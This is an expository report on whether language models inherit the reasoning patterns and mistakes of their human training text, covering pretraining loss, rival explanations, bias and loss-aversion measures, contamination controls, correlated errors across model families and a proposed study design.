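# Whether language models reproduce the reasoning patterns of their human training text, and how to test it

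## The hypothesis and how training could make it true

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. Developers make a model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous amount of text, including books, news, forum threads, scientific papers and code. People wrote most of this text, and much of it contains reasoning. The writers work through sums, argue about whether a rent is fair, explain why they sold a share, and make some mistakes. The inheritance hypothesis is that a model's patterns of reasoning come from the reasoning expressed in that text. Economists who use models as stand-ins for human subjects rely on some version of this hypothesis, as do researchers who predict an AI assistant's behaviour by asking what a person would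 do in its place.

The hypothesis needs testing, even though human text may seem the only possible source of a model's reasoning. The text contains only the words that people's thinking produced, and the loss that developers minimise in training does not determine how a model arrives at those words.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as simply a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁): for any context, a probability for every token that might come next. Developers adjust the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, or log loss:

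L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all N tokens to predict. The essay *Simulators*, which a writer under the name janus posted in 2022, has a neat example, the sentence "The answer is a question". It yields four exercises: predict "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on. Suppose a model gives the four right tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02 (invented figures). The negative natural logarithms are 4.6, 0.9, 2.3 and 3.9, and the loss is their mean, 2.9. An optimisation procedure then shifts the network's numbers slightly, so that those four tokens would have had higher probabilities, and moves on to the next text.

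The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, point out that log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule: on average it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. That has an odd consequence for mistakes. Take a coat that costs $100. The shop raises the price by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. The coat now costs $96, since 0.8 × 120 = 96, but it is tempting to let the two changes cancel and say $100. Suppose that 30% of the people who discuss this puzzle in the training text say $100 and the rest say $96. A model that puts probability q on $100 has an expected loss of

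−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.3. A model certain of the right answer would have an infinite loss. Nor would it help to split the difference at $97.20, which nobody wrote; as Horton and colleagues say, these models are more like random number generators than estimators. *Simulators* makes the same point about truth: training favours realistic text over correct text, human error included. The frequencies do depend on the context, so after a page of careful algebra the best q may be close to zero.

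### What prediction rewards

In many places, word frequencies aren't enough to predict text well, and reasoning can help. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. At some point the solution reads "347 × 8 =", followed by 2,776. A model that has learned only that some four-digit number belongs there must spread its probability over 9,000 candidates, for a loss of about 9.1 nats on the whole number, while a model that multiplies has a loss near zero. A model could instead memorise the products of all 81,000 pairs of a three-digit and a two-digit number. But there are hundreds of billions of pairs of six-digit numbers, and a procedure for multiplying them takes far less room than a table of their products.

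Training a model to predict text does seem to produce procedures. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) followed a model through successive stages of training. Early on, the model mainly learned the statistical regularities of language, which then served as a base for arithmetic. The paper concludes that training a network to predict accurately can organise its activity into something that works like a computation. The argument extends to prose, such as a forum post that weighs two job offers over several paragraphs. The last line depends on the weighing, so a model that keeps track of the salary, the commute and the poster's dislike of the boss will predict that line better than one that doesn't.

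But this argument shows only that the model learns some computation, which may not be the writer's. The loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns, so two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same loss even if they compute them differently. Most writers also leave out their working. If someone adds up a restaurant bill in their head and types only the total, any method of addition that gives the same total predicts the text equally well.

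Researchers have examined the insides of language models most closely on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which differs from the method taught in school. As *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes the finding, distinct neurons (single units of the network) encode different arithmetic strategies, and researchers can change the model's predictions by manipulating them. This may not rule out exact computation, since *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found shortcuts in a related task and still allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

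### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues whatever text it gets, so after a question it may write an answer or more questions, as though the text were an exam paper. With a suitable prompt, it will act as a rough assistant without further training. Marks and colleagues recall that researchers did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

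Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into a dependable assistant. They train it on worked examples and on people's preferences between answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A reasoning model is trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and writes out a long chain of steps before it answers.

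Pretraining compares a model's predictions with text that people wrote, while reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem compares the model's final answer with the correct one and doesn't require a human solution. The mix of these stages varies by model family, meaning the models of one developer that share a lineage of data and training methods, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Anthropic's Claude. The families probably share a lot of web text. They differ more in their later training.

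### Conclusions, errors and steps

"Models inherit human reasoning" can mean any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that a model usually gives the answer that people usually give to the same question. A stronger claim is that the model also gets the same questions wrong as people do, with the same wrong answers. On the coat puzzle, for example, its wrong answers would mostly be $100 and almost never $80 or $144. The strongest claim is that the model reaches its answer through the same intermediate results as people, with each result depending on the previous one in the same way.

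A language model can give the same answer as people but reach it by different steps. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine into 95. Nearly everyone would give the same answer, as would any current model, but children learn to add column by column. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. Yet when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. The paper tentatively suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do them "in its head" without any such guide.

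The school method may be the wrong comparison, though. Plenty of adults add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking 1 away, and some may well estimate first and then fix the last digit. We can't say that a model's steps differ from people's without knowing what people's steps are, and a textbook isn't much evidence of that. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

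Shared errors wouldn't settle whether a language model reasons as people do, because different steps can lead to the same wrong answer. If the correct sum is 95, a person who forgets to carry gets 85. A system that combines a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit also gets 85 if the estimate is ten too low.

### The economic version

Horton and colleagues apply the idea to economic behaviour. They call a language model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, and argue that training makes it an implicit computational model of humans. When they reran well-known economic experiments on models, they got results qualitatively similar to the human ones.

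Horton and colleagues say that a model learns about economic life from two kinds of text. In one, people reason about economic matters such as what to buy, how to bargain, how many hours to work, and what to do when prices rise. The other is published social science, including welfare theorems, estimates of how education affects income, and work on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The same idea often appears in both. For example, Horton and colleagues quote the Book of Proverbs, where a buyer criticizes the goods and then boasts about the purchase. Game theorists have a formal literature on this sort of cheap talk.

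A model can learn people's reasoning only from text in which people reason. A model that shows loss aversion because it has absorbed papers on loss aversion is applying a finding about people, much as an economist can predict a shopper's choice without sharing the shopper's feelings. This distinction matters less to Horton and colleagues, who want useful predictions and can get them from either kind of text. They compare a bad student of game theory, who memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, with a good one, who memorises what a Nash equilibrium is (a set of strategies in which each player's choice is the best reply to the others') and can find one in a new game. They think models are often more like the good student.

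That may be so, but it makes the channels harder to separate. A good student who can apply a theory has still learned it from a book. A model that learned published findings in this way could apply them despite new numbers and new wording. If it behaves like people in a rephrased experiment, it might be reasoning as they do, or it might be applying what it learned about behavioural economics. Horton and colleagues are most persuasive about everyday reasoning where they searched the literature and found no robust published result that the models could have learned to apply.

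Economists have long worried that text records what people say and not what they do. Horton and colleagues call this objection only superficially persuasive, because the internet also holds purchases, ratings and "stage whispers" about people's true intentions. For example, one of the three authors has a parent in construction who reads the other side's limit upside down off the paper in front of them, and models can now learn this trick from the published account. Such evidence only partly supports using models to simulate behaviour, since people still choose what to disclose. The objection has less force against the inheritance hypothesis, which concerns only the reasoning that people express. If people write flattering accounts of their choices, a model would inherit those accounts.

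### Rival accounts

The inheritance hypothesis is about why models answer as people do, so even a perfect match between their answers would not establish it. Suppose a model says that a $100 coat costs $100 again after its price goes up and down by the same percentage. The hypothesis is that the model makes this mistake because many writers in its training text made it. At least four other explanations could account for human-like answers, and different ones may apply to the same model on different questions.

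One possibility is that the model recalls published results. Its training data may contain the puzzle along with social-science commentary on how people get it wrong. If the model treats the question as a request for the typical answer, it could repeat the reported one, as it would recall a date. This risk is greatest with famous experiments, because their human results appear in many textbooks.

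Convergence on the correct answer would explain $96, so agreement on right answers is very weak evidence that a model reproduces human reasoning. A pocket calculator gives the same answer as people for 36 + 59 without having learned anything from them. Marks and colleagues mention neural networks that reached superhuman play in chess and Go without learning from human games. When such a network and a grandmaster choose the same move, the rules of the game are enough to explain it. Convergence might even explain some shared errors, if they come from a shortcut that is the best any system with limited time can do.

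A model could also answer 100 from statistics of text or numbers alone, without anything that resembles cancelling percentages. The number appears in the question, so the model could copy it. It is also round, as printed prices often are, so the model could produce it because such numbers are frequent. On this one puzzle, at least, the output would be indistinguishable from the human mistake.

Post-training can also add or remove a reasoning pattern. Raters who like quick, confident replies could push a model towards the tempting answer, and practice with percentages would push it back. Reasoning that a model picks up from worked examples written by people would still count as inherited, because those examples are human text too. Patterns learned from ratings and rewards would not, because these record which answers somebody favoured but not the reasoning behind them.

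### Models as simulators of authors

If models do inherit reasoning, it is unclear whose they inherit, because the people who wrote the training text disagree about nearly everything. One idea, dating back to at least 2022, is that a model simulates whichever writer the context suggests.

As a toy case, Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten propositions and has one unnamed author. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that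 state to its average over A articles, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time. The network's articles as a whole therefore didn't express one coherent set of beliefs, but its internal state did represent the type of author whose text it was continuing.

Andreas adds that none of this makes language models human-like in general. The toy authors also only list what they believe and never infer anything. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a model picks up a writer's beliefs, but doesn't test whether it also picks up the writer's reasoning.

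*Simulators* distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained predictor, from the simulacra, which are the characters it produces. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics and the simulacra to the things that obey those laws. A better predictor can therefore be better at predicting poor reasoners as well as good ones. If the context calls for a hasty shopper, a stronger base model could reproduce that shopper's mistake about the coat more faithfully than a weaker one.

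The current form of the idea is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, human habits should outlast post-training because the Assistant draws on characters from human text. Some mistakes are hard to explain this way. Models have written that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its written reasoning, then answered no, then retracted that answer. Marks and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model is trying to simulate a human-like character but lacks the ability to do it well. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for almost any strange mistake. It also weakens the claim that models reproduce human reasoning steps, because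 if the network's own limits affect the output, at least some of the steps come from the network and not from any person it learned from.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the view, expresses doubt about how complete the view is and whether it will hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training. In the LessWrong discussion of this piece, one commenter describes an alternative in which more reinforcement learning distorts the existing persona rather than switching the model to a new one. A reasoning model would then start from human habits and drift away from them, but the theory doesn't predict how far.

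## How to test for inherited reasoning across model families

The inheritance hypothesis and its four rivals can all explain human-like answers, so a useful test is one where their predictions differ. The table shows what each account predicts for five tests, assuming that account alone explains the answers.

| Account | New problems, absent from the training data | Questions where people err | Base model against post-trained version | Altered training text | Text by different groups of writers |
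|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Still human-like, mistakes included | Same wrong answers as people, at similar rates | Pattern already present in the base model | Pattern follows the reasoning: fewer mistaken passages, fewer mistakes | Answers follow the group that wrote the text |
| Recall of published results | Much less human-like, unless a known finding fits the new case | Match on famous mistakes, none on mistakes nobody has described | Present in the base model, perhaps easier to bring out afterwards | Pattern goes if the research literature goes | Answers follow what researchers have reported about each group |
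| Convergence on the correct answer | Still correct | Mostly correct, except where a shortcut is efficient | Depends on ability, at either stage | Little change while the model can still do the task | Same answers for every group |
| Statistics of text and numbers | Answers change with wording and numbers | Copied or round numbers, whether or not people choose them | Present in the base model | Pattern follows word and number frequencies, even with the reasoning scrambled | Answers follow each group's vocabulary and usual numbers |
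| Post-training | Whatever the ratings and rewards favoured | Mistakes that raters liked | Absent from the base model, or much weaker | Pretraining text matters little, ratings a lot | One manner for every group |

No single test in the table separates all five accounts. New problems are good for ruling out recall but poor for ruling out convergence, since a model that can multiply will solve a new multiplication problem for the same reason people do. Questions that people often get wrong are fairly good for ruling out convergence, but they don't rule out the possibility that the model has read about the error. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows whether a pattern arose in pretraining or post-training, but not why it arose.

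Of these tests, only altering the training text manipulates the supposed cause. In the earlier example, a $100 coat's price goes up by 20% and then down by 20%. Suppose a developer trains two models on identical text, except that 30% of the writers who discuss such price changes wrongly assume they cancel out in one version and 5% do in the other. If models inherit the mistake, the model trained on the 30% version should make it far more often. A clean version of this experiment is expensive because it needs a new pretraining run for each version of the text. A cheaper test, described later in this report, swaps the instruction data of two finished models.

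Comparing different groups of writers can help show whose reasoning a model has inherited. An accountant is presumably less likely than a hurried shopper to assume that the percentages cancel out, so a base model should make this mistake less often when it continues an accountant's text. But accountants also use different words and numbers, so the model's answers have to match those of real accountants, not just differ from the ones it gives for the shopper. Researchers can recruit people who speak a particular language or work in a particular profession, but for a past period they have to rely on what people wrote at the time.

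### Measuring bias and loss aversion

A bias score compares answers to two versions of a question, one of them neutral and the other with an added element that tends to lead people astray. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases. One pair tests anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. A marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The biased version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. If a₁ is the answer to the neutral version and a₂ the answer to the other, the score in its simplest form is

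b = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a shift in the direction of the bias comes out positive. A model that answers 50% and then 80% scores 30/80, or about 0.38. The score always lies between −1 and 1.

On this measure, a shift from 10% to 20% scores 0.5 and a shift from 80% to 90% scores 0.11, although both are a single step, so a model's score means little until people have answered the same pair. The sign of the score also matters. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picks options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any of the twenty real models. A score near zero may also mean that a model can't do the task. The smallest Llama model they tested looked almost unbiased on average, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

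The loss-aversion coefficient, usually written λ, says how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, estimate it from a series of coin tosses with a fixed prize and a growing loss. Take someone who accepts a toss to win $6 or lose $4, but refuses when the loss is $5. The loss at which this person would stop accepting lies somewhere between the two, so the estimate averages the two ratios:

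λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = (1.2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.35

A value of 1 means that losses and gains weigh the same, and a value below 1 means that gains weigh more.

The calculation assumes that acceptance turns into refusal at a single point, but some models have no such point. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted a curve to many such choices and found that larger losses made several models without extended reasoning more likely to accept, which it treats as a failure to represent the task. A coefficient computed from such answers is meaningless, so the first thing to check is whether a model accepts less often as the loss grows.

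The human value is also unsettled. Yechiam and Tarabeih list three meta-analyses of loss aversion, with average coefficients of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The lowest comes from a re-analysis of the data behind the highest, restricted to bets with gains and losses of equal size and no particular order. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports coefficients from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.585 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick is therefore less loss-averse than people by the highest human average and more loss-averse by the other two. Resolving this requires giving people and models the same bets.

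### Predicting individual choices

Bias scores and loss-aversion coefficients reduce behaviour to one number. A more demanding measure asks how well a model predicts each choice that people made. It is the log loss of pretraining again, with a recorded human choice in place of the next token. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses it in this form, which gives an average loss per decision:

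NLL = −(1/N) Σ log p(aₜ | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the situation a person faced, aₜ is what the person chose, and N is the number of choices. NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

If 70 out of 100 people accept a bet, a model that assigns acceptance a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and one that assigns 0.6 has a loss of 0.632. The lowest possible loss is 0.611, at a probability of exactly 0.7. A model that assigns 0.95 has a loss of 0.935. It picks the majority's choice but does worse than the 0.5 model because it assigns a probability of only 0.05 to refusal, which 30 people chose. This is common with models that assign probabilities near 0 or 1, and counting only matches with the majority would hide it.

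The floor of 0.611 exists because people differ from one another, and because the same person may choose differently next week. No model can get below it from the wording of the bet alone. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) turns this into a score, the share of predictable variation that a theory captures:

completeness = (baseline loss − model's loss) / (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss)

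With a coin flip as the baseline, the model that predicts 0.6 has a completeness of 0.061/0.082, or 0.74, and the model that predicts 0.95 has one of about −2.9.

In practice, the lowest achievable loss is unknown and has to be estimated from a limited number of people. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people judge the similarity of faces, shows how to bound the equivalent ceiling on prediction accuracy. Predicting each person's judgments from the average of everyone, including that person, slightly overestimates the ceiling because the person's own answers help predict themselves. Using the average of only the other people slightly underestimates it. The true ceiling lies between these two estimates, and a model that reaches that range has done as well as the data can show.

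Researchers can read probabilities directly from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, divide the probability of the token for "accept" by the total probability of all the tokens that express a decision. They leave out a pair of models if either puts less than 80% of its probability on those tokens, since the ratio is then unreliable. If a company doesn't reveal the probabilities, researchers can estimate them by sampling answers. The LAPITHS researchers drew 150 answers for each of 300 human decisions and used the frequencies as estimates. This method fails when a person makes a choice that never appears in the sample, because the estimated probability is then zero and the loss is infinite. That didn't happen in their data, but a study of models whose answers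 vary less should set a minimum probability beforehand.

Shapira and colleagues mainly report the correlation between a model's probabilities and human choices. Correlation is easier to interpret than log-likelihood, but it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are too high or too low overall. If people accept three bets 20%, 30% and 40% of the time and a model predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is perfect, but the model would score very poorly on log-likelihood. It seems best to report both measures.

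### Why wrong answers are informative

Agreement between models on wrong answers is better evidence of inherited reasoning than agreement on right ones. Similarly, if two students choose the same wrong options in a multiple-choice exam, the examiner has reason to investigate.

Suppose that each question has four options, three of them wrong. If a model and a person both err, and each picks a wrong option at random, they will pick the same one a third of the time. On 60 questions that both get wrong, we would expect about 20 matches by chance, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Forty matches would be more than five standard deviations above that. *HumanDec* (2026), a study of visual choices, uses this measure, which it defines as the fraction of jointly wrong trials with the same wrong choice. It separately measures whether a model and a person err on the same images. Both measures are useful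 because a model could fail on exactly the questions that people fail on but give different wrong answers.

A baseline of one third is right only if the three wrong options are equally attractive, which they rarely are. If a model and a person independently choose among them with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they match 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). One option might attract both just because it repeats a number from the question. To rule out the explanation based on text statistics, the baseline should therefore come from a crude predictor that sees only such surface features, and only agreement above that baseline needs another explanation.

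### Controls for contamination

Contamination means the training data includes the test or published results about it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, acknowledge this risk for their benchmark, which consists of established questionnaires. They also take their human scores from earlier literature, so a model could have been trained on both the questions and people's results.

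The simplest control is to reword the problem. Suppose a jacket costs $250, and a shop raises the price by 40% and later cuts it by 40%. The right answer is $210. A model that has memorized the coat puzzle might answer $96 or $100, while one that cancels the percentages will answer $250, so recall can now be told apart from the percentage error. Malberg and colleagues did this at scale by writing each test as a template with gaps and having GPT-4o fill them in for 200 management scenarios. They note that this may have given GPT-4o an unfair advantage when it was tested.

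Translating a puzzle from English into Estonian only partly controls for recall. A puzzle that appears on hundreds of English web pages may hardly appear in Estonian, but a model can use what it learned in English to answer in Estonian, so a human-like answer may still be recalled. Translation also changes the group of writers whose text the model draws on, so Estonian speakers have to answer the puzzle too.

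When a question is about invented things, a model can't draw on text about them. Yechiam and Tarabeih made up two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people had been found to prefer, for example, 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then had to choose between a lottery and a sure sum, and they chose the sure sum more often when it was in the currency that people liked. In another version, the reported choices revealed nothing about which currency people liked, since anyone would take 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, but they still swayed the models. Text about Tenits can't explain these results, but the models' training text also includes a great deal about lotteries, which might.

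Material from after the training cutoff, the date at which the training data ends, can't have been in the data. But post-training may use newer text than pretraining did, and a model with web search can look things up. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) checked whether leaked answers affected its results. It compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, then dropped those whose answers the models might have seen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77 before the exclusion and 0.78 on the 414 questions that remained. A later section describes a test that applies the cutoff to economists' opinions.

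None of these controls stops a model from applying a finding that it has learned. Yechiam and Tarabeih provide some evidence that this is a serious problem. When they put abstracts of the three meta-analyses of loss aversion into the prompt, the amount of loss aversion an abstract reported predicted how loss-averse the models were, even though the abstracts called it a bias. The abstracts were in the prompt and not in training data, but the result shows that describing a bias to a model can be enough to produce it.

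A better control is to give people new kinds of problems, keep those that produce a common wrong answer nobody has described before, and then test models whose training ended before the study began. If these models make the same mistake, they can't have learned it from the literature. This is laborious, and there may not be many undocumented mistakes left to find in well-studied areas like gambling. There are probably more in problems about rents, wages and household budgets.

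### Why ten families are not ten confirmations

If ten model families all give the same wrong answer of $250 for the jacket, that may be little more evidence than one family giving it. The families have learned from much of the same web text, and developers also train models on the outputs of other models, either on purpose or because the web now contains so many of them. A quirk from one company's post-training can therefore turn up in another company's base model.

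There is a standard way to work out how much more. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. Let each of n families show a pattern with probability p, so that each result has a variance of p(1 − p). If the results were independent, their average would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every two results have a correlation of r, the covariances between them add to this, and the variance becomes

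p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Averaging a result over n model families with pairwise correlation r gives the same variance as averaging over n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent families. For ten families with a correlation of 0.6, that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent families. Adding more families hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

Estimates of the correlation vary a lot with the task:

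- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For human annotators, the corresponding effective number was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the average of 0.77 for three forecasting models compares with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical of human forecasters. The three models count as 1.2.
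- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) puts the correlation among five models at about 0.52, so that they count as 1.6.

Choosing models from different families makes their errors only somewhat less correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used probes to study 15 open-weight models from five families. Probes are simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The errors correlated at 0.36 between two models of the same family and at 0.26 between two models of different families. At those values, ten models from one family would count as 2.4 independent models, and ten models from ten families would count as 3.0.

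The largest comparison measures how often models agree on wrong answers. This rate shouldn't be used as r in the formula. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

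The formula for the effective number assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated, but this isn't always true. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of Claude and Gemini hardly correlated across 62 tasks (0.12), while those of a cluster of other models correlated at 0.90 on average. The formula would give a misleading answer for a group with such uneven correlations, so a study should report the correlation of every pair before it reports an effective number.

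Different models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, though how similar is disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical, and found averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of different models. They suggest shared data and training on model outputs as possible causes, but couldn't establish either. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues compared scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But without people's answers to the same requests,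 we can't tell whether models are more alike than people are. That comparison matters most for the inheritance hypothesis, and it is much easier to make using errors on questions with fixed options.

If models inherit their mistakes from shared text, their errors should correlate. The rival accounts predict this as well, so showing that models agree with each other doesn't show that they agree with people. In Kohli's data, the "correct" label for each item was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. All nine models disagreed with that majority on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these joint errors, the models labeled an item a contradiction when most people did not, so models from seven families shared a habit that differed from the human one.

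The same caution applies to repeated runs of a single model. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat each session with a model as one participant in an experiment, which is common practice. But *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. Repeated runs are a good way to estimate a model's probabilities, but they don't count as independent participants.

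### A complete study design

One study that could decide between the accounts is the following. The numbers are suggestions, but it is important that the researchers publish them before anyone sees an answer.

Shapira and colleagues collected 120 pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, from 23 families. A study can reasonably start with the seven largest families, which are Qwen, Gemma, Falcon, Llama, OLMo, DeepSeek and SmolLM, and test a base model, its post-trained version and, where there is one, a reasoning model from each. Researchers can run the same tests on closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, but without public base models the results can't show when a pattern arose. The study first gives base models plain text and post-trained models their usual chat format. It then tests both kinds of model in both formats, as in Shapira and colleagues' controls, to separate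 the effects of format from those of training.

The main task has 1,000 new problems about prices, wages, rents and savings, each with one right option and three wrong ones. At least 200 should involve mistakes that the researchers have newly found in people. One smaller set uses coin tosses to estimate the loss-aversion coefficient, and another uses pairs of questions to calculate bias scores. Every problem also has a reworded version with new numbers and a version with an invented setting, and 200 are also translated. The options appear in reverse order half of the time. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) measures how much a model's choices change with the order of the options. If a model's answers mostly follow the order, they don't show a preference.

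The human sample consists of 1,000 adults who answer 60 problems each, so that every problem gets 60 answers. Another 200 people, native speakers of the second language, do the same for the translated problems. All participants work in a supervised room without phones, because someone at home could ask a chatbot, and the study would then compare models with models. Everyone answers ten of the problems again two weeks later to measure consistency, and a hundred participants also write down every intermediate result. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset with the answers of over 2,000 people to over 500 questions, including one on loss aversion. It would be adequate for a pilot but is less suitable for the main test, because newer models may have trained on it.

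Finally, the researchers train small models from scratch on four versions of the same text, several times each. In version A, 30% of the passages about one kind of price problem contain the usual mistake. In version B, only 5% do. Version C is A without any research about the mistake. Version D is A with the steps of each passage scrambled, which keeps the words and numbers but removes the reasoning. If models inherit the mistake, those trained on A and C should make it often and those trained on B and D rarely. If the cause is recall of published results, the rate should drop in C. If it is text statistics, the rate should not drop in D. If it is convergence, the rate should be roughly the same for all four. Small models may not behave like large ones, but if the effect is absent in these models, it would be hard to assume it exists in others.

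The decision rule has a line for each strength of the hypothesis. Anything between support and refutation counts as undecided.

| Claim | Supports it | Refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusions | Completeness of at least 0.5 on new problems, and a lower loss than a predictor that knows only the right answers | Completeness below 0.2, or no improvement on that predictor |
| Same errors | The model errs at least half as often as people, and its wrong answers match theirs at least 15 points more often than the surface predictor's do | It errs less than a quarter as often as people, or the advantage over the surface predictor is below 5 points |
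| Same steps | Changing an intermediate result inside the model changes its answer as it would change a person's, in at least two thirds of trials | This happens in fewer than a third of trials |

The test uses 1,000 problems because of the second line. If a model and people both err on about 250 of them, the match rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to distinguish an advantage of 5 points from one of 15. If they both erred on only 60, the margin would be 12 points and most results would be inconclusive.

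The test of steps works only on models whose internals researchers can change. Solving the jacket problem correctly means first calculating $350, the price after the increase. If a model does this and researchers replace the $350 with $300 inside it, its answer should change to $180, which is 60% of $300. People who let the percentages cancel never calculate the $350, so a model that reasons as they do should still answer $250.

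Meeting a criterion in the table shows only that a model resembles people. To count as inheritance, the result must meet two further conditions. First, the pattern must be present in the base models or come from worked examples that people wrote. Second, the small models trained on versions A and C must make the mistake at least twice as often as those trained on B and D. If a model resembles people but the training runs turn out differently, the result supports whichever rival explanation predicted that outcome.

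The researchers also compute the correlation between families from their own data and report the effective number of families next to the actual number. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, seven families are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. An eighth would barely raise that number, so any leftover money is better spent on more versions of the training text.

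## Logic and everyday problems: shared mistakes and shared steps

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. In the first, all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. In the second, all students read, some people who read are professors, and therefore some students are professors. People often call the first argument valid but are much less likely to accept the second, even though both have the same invalid form. In the first, for example, the premises could be true and the conclusion false if none of the readers who write essays were students.

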